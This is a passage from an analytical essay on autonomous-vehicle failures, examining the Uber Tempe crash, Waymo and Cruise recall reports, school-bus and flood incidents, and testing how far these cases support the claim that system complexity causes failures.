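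Uber also capped the rate at which braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the brakes needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, longer than the time remaining. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact, and raised the build-up limit to 20, which shortens the 1.4 seconds to 0.35. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking from that point under the new settings would have reduced the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to about 23.

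The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the test on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

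The incompatible braking systems are the best evidence in this case that complexity itself can cause trouble. Each worked on its own, but they interfered with each other in the same car, much as Perrow's theory would predict. Yet the engineers knew about the interference in advance. After the crash, they moved Uber's radars to another frequency and worked out when each system should have priority. Running both systems gives the car more sensors to combine, which makes it more complex by Haug and colleagues' measure, but the NTSB concluded that running both made testing safer.

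### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time.

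The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. This can cancel out much of the benefit of better software. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and an operator misses one error in ten, causing a crash every 10,000 hours on average. Engineers then make the software ten times as reliable, but the operator relaxes and misses half of its errors. The crash rate only halves, to one every 20,000 hours.

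Uber had done little to guard against this. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car. After a tablet simplified the second person's job of recording events, Uber cut the number to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rules on phone use. Uber's driverless-car division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

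The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable".

### The supposed clash between sensors

Haug and colleagues instead write that the car killed "because of a clash between three sensors", and use the crash to illustrate the danger of conjunctive systems, which act on combinations of readings. They cite an NPR news story, also published by KPBS as *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). The story reports that the car used "a fusion" of radar, lidar and a camera, meaning that the software combined their readings, but it does not mention a clash. Haug and colleagues quote the word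 "fusion" earlier in their paper.

The investigators' data don't show a clash either. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical companion to the final report, states that the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Its timeline attributes the first label to radar and all the later ones to lidar, so nearly all the relabelling happened while the labels came from a single sensor.

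The idea that combining the sensors caused trouble is partly true. Radar had estimated Herzberg's speed at the first detection, but 0.4 seconds later the software treated the lidar reading as a new object and lost that estimate. The flaw was in how the software passed information from one sensor to another, and it could occur without the readings conflicting.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In a simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence about how the software would handle other situations.

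The old tracking rule could have failed on any road and in any light, whenever a person, a pram, a cyclist or any other object moved across the car's path and its label kept changing. Under the counting argument, these are countless contingencies, but they share one failure mode, and Uber addressed it without removing any sensors. Like most of the faults in Kuhn and colleagues' records, this one needed few conditions to trigger. Many more had to coincide before it killed somebody, including the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system and the operator's phone use.

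### Plastic bags and a husky in the snow

The evidence for the plastic-bag incidents is much weaker. Haug and colleagues write that a driverless car can mistake a stationary bag for a large rock and a windblown one for a deer. They cite an article on wireless vehicle communications for the first claim and one on the ethics of driverless cars for the second, but they name no car, date or place. Mind Matters' *When AI Fails, the Results Are Sometimes Amusing. Sometimes Not* quotes a 2019 article in which Marks describes a car swerving to avoid a flying bag, again without identifying the car.

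Such mistakes are plausible because a car's sensors can measure a bag's shape but not its weight. As evidence, though, they are closer to Cummings's example of a car braking for a shadow than to the crash in Tempe. If bags are also an overlooked known, as Haug and colleagues believe, the designers missed a common object, and we can explain the error without assuming that the number of situations multiplies.

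In the husky story, a neural network trained to detect wolves mislabelled a photograph of a husky. The training pictures of wolves all had snow in them, so the network had learned to detect snow, which was also in the husky picture. Classifiers use the same kind of shortcut with water birds photographed over water.

Haug and colleagues take the story from a 2017 TEDx talk. Its value as evidence depends on why the training pictures were so lopsided. If it was an accident, the developers had missed a real flaw. If researchers chose snowy pictures on purpose, perhaps to find out whether people would notice a bad model, the mistake was part of their experiment. The story would then still show how a model can learn the wrong clue, but not that a complex system had surprised its makers.

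The mistake doesn't require much complexity. A program that measured only a picture's average brightness might separate wolves from dogs in such a collection, and it would probably fail on the same husky.

Justin Bui, who discusses the incidents with Marks and Haug in Mind Matters, gives another example of a simple system going wrong. He built what he called a "simple little" network to tell cats from dogs, and it was right about 97% or 98% of the time, but it labelled a kumquat a dog. If "cat" and "dog" were its only labels, it could not have answered correctly. A more complex program might well have had a third option, such as "neither".

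### A quiz, a chess match and a missile warning

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the US television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. During the contest, a human contestant answered "What are the 20's?", the host ruled it wrong, and Watson then gave the same answer. Haug and colleagues write that the programmers had made no provision for answers the host had already rejected, and describe this omission as apparently easy to correct. But Watson could avoid repeating a rejected answer only if it received the other contestants' answers, and that input counts as additional complexity in Haug and colleagues' model.

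The chess story seems to combine two different moves. As Haug and colleagues tell it, a strange move by IBM's Deep Blue in its 1997 match against world champion Garry Kasparov unsettled him so badly that he lost. A chess expert praised the move as a refined way of defending while ahead. Years later, Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, revealed that a bug had made the program choose a move at random.

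Mind Matters also quotes an article by Mark Robert Anderson that conflicts with this account. Anderson writes that Kasparov won the game in which the random move occurred, and that IBM fixed the bug before the next game. He adds that the move still shook Kasparov's confidence for the rest of the match. An expert would be unlikely to praise a move for defending a lead if the program made it at random in a game it went on to lose. The praise was probably for a move in another game, though confirming this would require a record of the match. Either way, an ordinary programming bug caused the random move.

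The false missile warning came on 26 September 1983, when Oko, a Soviet satellite system, reported incoming American missiles. Haug and colleagues write that the system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles, and that the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and did not act on the warning. Oko did not use machine learning, so the incident is not evidence of how learned models fail, but it is a good example of an unusual input causing a dangerous mistake.

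For both Oko and the Uber car, the last safeguard was a person who was supposed to catch the machine's errors. Petrov was paying attention and doubted the alarm. The operator in Tempe was watching a television show, and the car gave no alarm until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The harm from a machine's error can therefore depend heavily on people and procedures, which the counting model leaves out.

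### What a list of failures can establish

These cases show that automated systems can fail in situations their designers did not plan for. One well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that a certain kind of failure can't happen. The better-documented cases also show how the systems failed. The Tempe investigation was especially useful because it led to specific changes in Uber's software, brakes and supervision.

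Testing whether failures increase with complexity requires comparing simple and complex systems, including those that worked. Haug and colleagues chose their six incidents because something had gone wrong. They also don't calculate the number of contingencies for any of the systems, so we can't rank the incidents by complexity and compare that ranking with a failure rate.

Their examples of reliable systems have a similar weakness. They write that Harpy, an Israeli missile that homes in on radar, has "historically worked without flaw" because its task is narrow, but they don't report how many were launched or how many failed. They also give no such figures for Aegis, which they call reliable despite its complexity. Its loose coupling may be the reason, but testing a theory that can explain both reliable and unreliable complex systems takes more than a few chosen examples.

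Famous failures are also a biased sample. Suppose there are 10,000 simple machines and 100 complex ones, and 1% of each kind fail badly in a year, which makes 100 simple failures and one complex one. If newspapers report every failure of a complex machine but only one in 100 failures of simple ones, readers will hear about one of each. Knowing that complex machines are much rarer, they may conclude that those machines are far more dangerous, although the failure rates are identical.

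Besides the Tempe crash that killed Herzberg, Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which its test cars were driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two, a bent post in one and a parked car in the other, after the operator had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. The fatal crash was therefore not typical of what went wrong, and the earlier records would not have led a reader to expect it.

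We also can't infer much about the failure rate from a single death. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If we treat the trips as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of deaths runs from about one in two million trips to one in 9,000. Even this range makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since we are examining this route only because somebody died on it.

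## Ordinary objects misread on the road

The NTSB examined the Tempe crash closely because somebody died in it. Most misreadings cause minor damage, block a lane or have no effect, and no independent agency reconstructs them in such detail. The public learns about them from drivers' videos, local news and the recall reports that companies file with NHTSA. These records usually show which stage of the driving software went wrong, although some are much stronger evidence than others.

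### The moon as a yellow light

Two videos by Tesla drivers spread widely in 2021. In one, a low, yellowish moon hangs above the road while the car's screen shows a yellow traffic light. The driver complained that the car kept slowing down. In the other, a Tesla follows a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, and the screen shows them as live signals.

In a camera image, a low moon looks like a yellow disc above the road. Lidar would have detected no object there, but Tesla's cars don't carry it. The software correctly recognised the traffic lights on the truck but failed to detect that they controlled no junction. A map of the fixed signals along the route would have helped in both cases, because it would show neither the moon nor the truck. Maps and lidar make a system more complex, so a simpler car would probably have done no better.

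The videos are weak evidence. The screen shows the driver a simplified picture, which may differ from the information that controls the car. A short clip doesn't show why the car slowed, or how often it had driven under a similar moon without trouble. Neither video shows a crash, and both cars were using Level 2 driver assistance.

Regulators have paid more attention to what Tesla's cameras miss in poor visibility. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's "Full Self-Driving" feature, also a Level 2 system, in about 2.4 million vehicles. Four crashes had been reported in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and one of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Reported crashes are better evidence than videos of a screen, but opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and four crashes alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate.

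### A pickup at an angle and a bus with a hidden front

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving along the center turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

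Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of how the pickup would move. A trailer normally follows the vehicle in front of it, but this pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, which kept it at an angle and off to one side.

The report doesn't include the software's prediction, but a simple example shows how such an error could arise. Suppose the pickup moved straight ahead at 20 miles per hour with its body angled 15 degrees to the road. Software that forecast its path from the direction its body pointed would predict a sideways movement of about 2.3 metres per second. After a second and a half, the forecast would place the pickup about a lane to the side when it was actually still in front of the car.

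Waymo called this arrangement "exceptionally rare", which is plausible even though pickups and tow trucks are common. Few separate conditions had to coincide, despite the company's long description of the fault. The turned wheels account for both the angle and the offset, and the only other condition was that the pickup be in the car's path. Two collisions in a few minutes don't show that the arrangement was common, since both cars ran the same software and met the same pickup. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January.

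Cruise's collision with an articulated bus in San Francisco also began with a wrong forecast. In Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company lists three events that had to happen in order:

- The car detected both the front and the rear section of an articulated vehicle.
- The vehicle then moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one.
- Within a few seconds, it slowed down close to the car.

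On 23 March 2023, a bus pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise car. Its rear section soon blocked the car's view of its front section. When the bus slowed, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, according to The Robot Report.

Missy Cummings gave a different account, writing that the software had relied on the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct lidar data. Cruise's report mentions neither. In both accounts, the car relied on an expectation about the bus while the back of the bus was in plain view, but the claim about rejected lidar data is less certain than Cummings's article suggests.

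An ordinary emergency brake that reacts to anything getting closer might well have avoided this collision, without inferring anything about the hidden half of the bus. But a car that stopped tracking every hidden object would also lose track of a cyclist who had just passed behind a parked van. The better remedy is to keep tracking hidden objects and give more weight to the visible part of the bus.

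Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, but the sequence of events that led to this collision may have been rare, since Cruise found no other collision caused by the same fault. Tests covering every pair of conditions could still have missed the fault, because a test with the same bus and the same braking might have ended without a collision if the bus's front section had never come into view.

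The fault was also new. Cruise traced it to a software release of 12 January 2023, 70 days before the collision, and issued a correction two days after the crash. Software updates had therefore added and then removed a failure mode while the buses and streets stayed the same. In a blog post quoted in Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023), chief executive Kyle Vogt called the incident "unique". The sequence of events may have been unique, but the fault was so recent that there had been little time for it to happen again.

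### A utility pole judged harmless

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the surface where the car could drive.
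- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, as it might be when the car pulled over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the score is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. Without such an estimate, a car would stop for every leaf and puff of steam. This car underestimated the harm, which is the opposite of the error a car makes when it brakes hard for a plastic bag. Given the last condition, a rubbish bin beside the pole might have prevented the crash, because the car would have steered around the bin and missed the pole as well.

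The pole was an ordinary object. The Drive (2024) reported that the alley was lined with poles standing at street level inside yellow lines. A pole with no kerb in front of it is less common than one on a pavement, but anybody who drove down that alley would have seen several.

A collision that needed four conditions would fit the software fault records collected by Richard Kuhn and his colleagues, in which no fault needed more than six. The comparison is rough because one of the four is the software's own mistaken score, which a tester cannot set in advance, and another is that the pole was in the way, which is true of the obstacle in any collision. A tester would only need to find a pole in an alley with nothing around it and ask the car to pull over there.

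Because all four conditions were necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the crash. Waymo removed two by changing how its software responds to poles and adding hard road edges to the map. According to The Drive, the software change gave poles a higher damage score. Unlike the map change, it should also help with poles that nobody has mapped. All 672 cars had both changes by 6 June. The Drive reported that engineers installed the software at the company's premises instead of over the air.

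A much simpler device could have prevented this collision too. Many ordinary cars have parking sensors, and a rule to stop when something solid is half a metre away would have been enough. That rule would sometimes leave a taxi stuck beside a hedge, which is a nuisance. But simple rules are easier to defend when the car is moving slowly, because a needless stop at walking pace is much less serious than one on a freeway.

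### Sixteen collisions with gates and chains

Waymo's least informative recall report covers the most collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked the company about seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 collisions injured anyone.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected or how the Waymo ADS responded". This does not specify whether the cars failed to detect the barriers, misjudged them or planned badly around them. The cause may also have differed between collisions.

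Chains are hard to detect because they are thin. Lidar beams spaced 0.1 degrees apart are about 3.5 centimetres apart at a distance of 20 metres, so much of a chain one centimetre thick can lie between two rows of beams. A gate is larger, but it may be open on one visit and closed on the next. Removing sensors would make chains harder to detect, so a simpler system is unlikely to solve this part of the problem.

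Gates and chains are common at the entrances to car parks and private roads. A rare combination of conditions is also a less likely explanation for sixteen collisions in two years than it was in the case of the pickup. Waymo wrote that it had already identified the problem and was working on it when the investigation began. It finished installing the new software in December 2024, and claimed only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

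The collision on 11 December happened after this software was released on 7 November but before it reached the last car on 26 December, so the car involved may not have had the update yet. Waymo doesn't identify the version it was running. The collision would show that the repair was incomplete only if the car already had the update.

### The car that slowed for a flood and drove in

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to local reporting summarised in WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). The software recognised this hazard, unlike the pole, but chose the wrong response.

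Waymo described the defect as specific to faster roads but did not explain why speed mattered. One possible reason is that stopping has costs too. Let *p* be the chance that the water is too deep, *D* the damage from driving into deep water, and *B* the cost of stopping for water that is actually shallow. Leaving smaller costs aside, the car should stop when:

p × D > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as:

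p > B / (B + D)

If *D* is 500 times *B*, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. On a fast road, a stationary car may cause a rear-end collision. If this makes *B* 25 times as large, the threshold rises to 25 in 525, or nearly 5%. The car could then sensibly drive through some water that it would stop for in a side street. But once the car and the traffic behind it have slowed down, stopping is less dangerous, and the threshold should fall again.

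The incident required only a flooded lane and a faster road, and neither is very unusual in a city with heavy storms. Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in San Antonio on 4 April, 16 days earlier. The rule "stop if the water may be too deep" would have kept the car out of the creek, but it would also make more cars stop at puddles.

### Keeping cars away from water

Waymo responded on the day of the accident by restricting where and when its cars could drive, in effect narrowing their operational design domain. It changed their maps and tightened its weather controls to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The restrictions applied to all 3,791 vehicles in the recall, but a car that still met deep water would have the same software as before.

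The measure depends on knowing in advance where the water will be. Official alerts feed into the signals Waymo uses to prepare its fleet, according to Quartz (2026), but in Atlanta on 20 May, heavy rain and blocked drains flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that Waymo's own triggers had not taken effect either. An empty car entered a flooded road and stopped there for about an hour (Quartz, 2026).

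Human drivers also misjudged the storm. WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in metro Atlanta after ride gets stuck in flash* (2026) describes how Ayesha Imran, a driver, became trapped beside the Waymo car and climbed out through her window. FOX 5 Atlanta reported that several ordinary cars were completely under water. A flash flood is therefore a poor example of a hazard that any person would handle without thought. In Austin earlier that month, however, witnesses told reporters that a Waymo car stalled because of water on the road while human drivers passed easily in the next lane, according to Traffic Technology Today.

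After the Atlanta storm, Waymo suspended service in five cities according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, or six according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). It paused service in Dallas and Houston as a precaution before forecast storms. Suspending service prevents flood accidents but leaves passengers without a taxi in bad weather. Accident counts alone would therefore overstate how well the service worked for them on those days.

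The next large storm mostly caused the opposite problem. On 18 November 2026, San Francisco had 2.31 inches of rain, nearly its average for all of November. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) describes one Waymo car stopped on a flooded crossing while traffic drove around it, and another stopped in the road with its passenger inside. The city's mayor counted at least five stranded Waymo cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger said that company staff took half an hour to remotely move her car out of a flooded junction and into the right-hand lane.

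Some of these cars may have stopped out of caution and others because the water disabled them. Those that stopped out of caution avoided the San Antonio error, but a car blocking the shallowest lane of a flooded street can delay other traffic, including ambulances. Waymo had watched the forecast and reduced its fleet for hours before it suspended service across the Bay Area at about 11 a.m., when the streets were already flooding. Five days later, with more storms forecast, it suspended service at 4 a.m.

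The recall still seems to lack a permanent repair. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, noted that Waymo had supplied no final remedy, and it required an amended report. Engadget later wrote that Waymo had issued a software update for the problem, but Waymo's report and NHTSA's letter describe only new maps and operating limits. Coverage of the November storms mentions no final remedy, and on 23 November the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) again mentioned only the tighter weather limits and Waymo's statement that it was working on further software.

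Waymo could fix the pole problem in about two weeks because a permanent pole is nearly always something to avoid. Water is harder to judge because it may be a puddle or a river, and its surface hides its depth. Judging it better might require better depth estimates, slower approaches, information from other cars or a different balance between the two errors. Most of these would make the system more complex.

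### What recall reports leave out

Manufacturers write these reports themselves. NHTSA can ask questions and demand amendments, but the public reads the company's account. Waymo discussed the towed pickup with the agency on five dates and wrote that it had "carefully considered" the points NHTSA raised, but did not say what they were. In the same report, Waymo called the collisions low in severity and the circumstances exceptionally rare, but gave no figures that would let a reader check how rare they were.

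Important events can also be missing. Waymo's account of the San Antonio flood ends with the car proceeding at reduced speed. It omits that the creek carried the car away and that another car had needed rescuing from high water 16 days before. Waymo may have regarded the earlier incident as a different problem.

The standard form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in its reports on the pickup, the pole and the gates, and left the field blank for the flood. Cruise also entered "NR" in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), although it explained the forecasting error elsewhere on the form. A search of the cause field alone would therefore find no explanation in any of the five reports.

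Even the fuller descriptions rarely identify the training data, rule or model behind a wrong forecast or low score. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on school buses, goes further than most by mentioning features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, attributes the problem to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so it leaves the cause uncertain, as the report on gates does.

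A company has a reason to describe its faults narrowly, because a fault that needs four conditions looks rarer than one that needs two. Engineers also have a good reason to be specific, since they want to identify exactly what went wrong. Without the car's data, an outsider can't easily tell whether a narrow description is accurate or just makes the fault look rarer than it is.

The dates show how late some of the information arrives:

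| Case | First event in the report | Repair in all affected cars | Report filed | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus (Cruise) | 23 March 2023 | 25 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 | 300 |
| Towed pickup (Waymo) | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 16 February 2024 | 444 |
| Utility pole (Waymo) | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 | 672 |
| Gates and chains (Waymo) | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 | 1,212 |
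| Flooded road (Waymo) | 20 April 2026 | Interim limits only, 20 April 2026 | Early May 2026 | 3,791 |

In the first four cases, the company finished the repair before filing the report. For gates and chains, the report came almost two and a half years after the first collision NHTSA asked about. Anyone counting faults from recall reports will therefore miss some that companies have already found and even repaired.

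The number of vehicles in the last column mainly reflects the size of the fleet, as each company listed 100% of the affected cars as defective because they all shared the fault. The number rises more than twelvefold from the first recall to the last, but this doesn't mean that the later faults were twelve times as serious.

None of these reports records how often cars encountered the same kind of object safely. Sixteen collisions with gates and chains would be one in 625 encounters if the fleet had encountered 10,000 such barriers, and one in 62,500 if it had encountered a million. The reports also omit the size of the models and the number of sensors that contributed to each error, so they can't show whether a simpler version of the same car would have failed less often. Cruise's report comes closest, because it dates the fault to a particular release, but it doesn't describe what that release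 added to the software.

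## Faults that returned after repair or struck a whole fleet

Haug and colleagues expect testing to expose mistakes that designers can then correct. A software recall makes such corrections in cars already in service. If the same kind of incident happens again, the repair may have been incomplete. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes after the company changed its software to prevent both. Because thousands of cars run the same software, a single fault can affect many of them on the same day.

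### A feature meant to keep buses moving

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA wrote in a letter to the company that the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, passed close to students getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and then passed the stop arm on the other side. The agency opened its investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

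In the recall report that followed in December, Waymo described a fault in cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus. Its software included features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

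The features had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so the fault required both the old features and the new predictions. It is the clearest interaction fault in Waymo's recall reports, and a good example of what Sculley and colleagues called entanglement, because a change to the predictions altered how the car behaved at a school bus's stop sign. A tester who compared the new predictions with what road users did might have found them more accurate than the old ones. Exposing the fault would have required keeping a car waiting at a school bus until the bus was ready to leave, and repeating that test even though the previous version had passed it.

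A simpler car without these features would have stayed where it was, but it would also be more likely to block buses and ambulances. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo cars angered San Francisco officials by repeatedly blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo kept the features but changed their priority, so that staying put for a school bus now comes before getting out of another vehicle's way.

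The company found the fault through its own monitoring. The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. In October, engineers identified the cause while studying an increase in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. The increase suggests that cars had sometimes passed buses in this way before the August release, for other reasons. If so, fully repairing this fault would only have returned the rate to its earlier level.

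### Buses passed after the update

Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November 2025. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 incidents since the start of the school year. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Unless the company and the district counted differently, at least seven of the 19 incidents had another cause.

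In a letter dated 20 November and quoted by Government Technology, the district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* (2025) reports that five incidents that month happened after Waymo said it had made changes. These five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because the cars received it over 12 days and some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

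The incident of 1 December is much stronger evidence. Two weeks after the last car received the update, a Waymo car passed a bus that was loading students and had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the updates had raised performance to "a level better than human drivers". The incident does not contradict him, because a fleet that passed one stopped bus in 1,000 would still do better than drivers who passed one in 100. But Waymo's recall report gives no rate for its cars or for human drivers, although the company's Safety Board looked at figures for human drivers before deciding on the recall.

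The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. This would have narrowed the operational design domain by about eight hours each school day, and it would have worked whatever caused the incidents. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

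### The remote assistant who answered "No"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a wide street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three others then passed the bus in an adjacent lane. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent Waymo's remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it. Nobody was hurt.

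The weather was clear and it was daylight, so street conditions do not explain the assistant's answer. The assistant may have had a poor picture, looked at the wrong vehicle or pressed the wrong button. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March. It also mentioned another incident, two days after this one, involving a bus on a special-needs route, but did not say what the car or an assistant had done.

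According to the preliminary account, the car in Austin stopped correctly, and a person's mistake set it moving again. If that is right, this failure differs from the one in the December recall report, in which the car moves off because it calculates that it is in the way. It also differs from the Tempe case, where the operator failed to correct the software's error.

Suppose cars stop correctly for 1,000 school buses but are unsure about 100 of them and ask an assistant. If assistants answer 2% of these questions wrongly, they will send two cars past a bus. A car that always waited for the lights to stop would avoid both errors, but it might be stuck for an hour behind a bus parked for the day. Waymo could also require a second assistant to confirm any "No". If the assistants' errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 2,500 questions. But two people who see the same poor picture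 may well make the same mistake.

Only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning was Waymo's. This makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers plausible, at least for this street, but a single scene is not enough to show how often either kind of driver stops. The vehicle behind the Waymo car may also have passed the bus only because the Waymo car did.

### What the lack of citations shows

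On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents" occurred after the date of the remedy.

Most of the incidents can occur after a repair that worked fairly well, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months when Waymo corrected it, and almost a year then passed before the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following 12. Most would have come after the repair, but the monthly number would have fallen by 75%, from 10 to 2.5. The repair would still have been incomplete, because incidents continued.

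Waymo replied that it had received "no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Excluding summer holidays, that period includes about 20 school weeks. In the autumn of 2025, Austin had issued more than one citation a week. If citations had continued at one a week and were independent of each other, the chance of receiving none in 20 weeks would be *e*^−20, or about two in a billion, so luck is a very poor explanation. The cars may have improved or met fewer buses, or the police may have issued fewer citations for the same behaviour.

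NHTSA's reason and Waymo's reply can both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. In that case, the November repair was incomplete and later changes helped more. The public record does not show whether the cars in those incidents still had the original fault, had a different one, or acted on wrong answers from remote assistants. Each explanation would call for a different repair.

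### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. According to Baron, its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, had told reporters shortly before that construction and police activity could be different on freeways. Freeway roadworks were therefore what Haug and colleagues call a "known unknown", a condition the designers had already identified.

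The first reported failures came five months later in Phoenix. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs and entered a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction.

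In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described such a ride in May. He said that there were construction signs and lights, that police chased the car, and that it sped up. His account fits Waymo's description of cars that "enter and drive at speed" in these zones, though a frightened passenger may misjudge speed.

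Waymo gave two explanations for the May entries and did not say whether one or both applied. The software may have put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, or it may not have recognised the roadworks. The company did not name the other dangers, but a car might, for example, have had slow traffic ahead and what looked like an empty lane beyond the cones.

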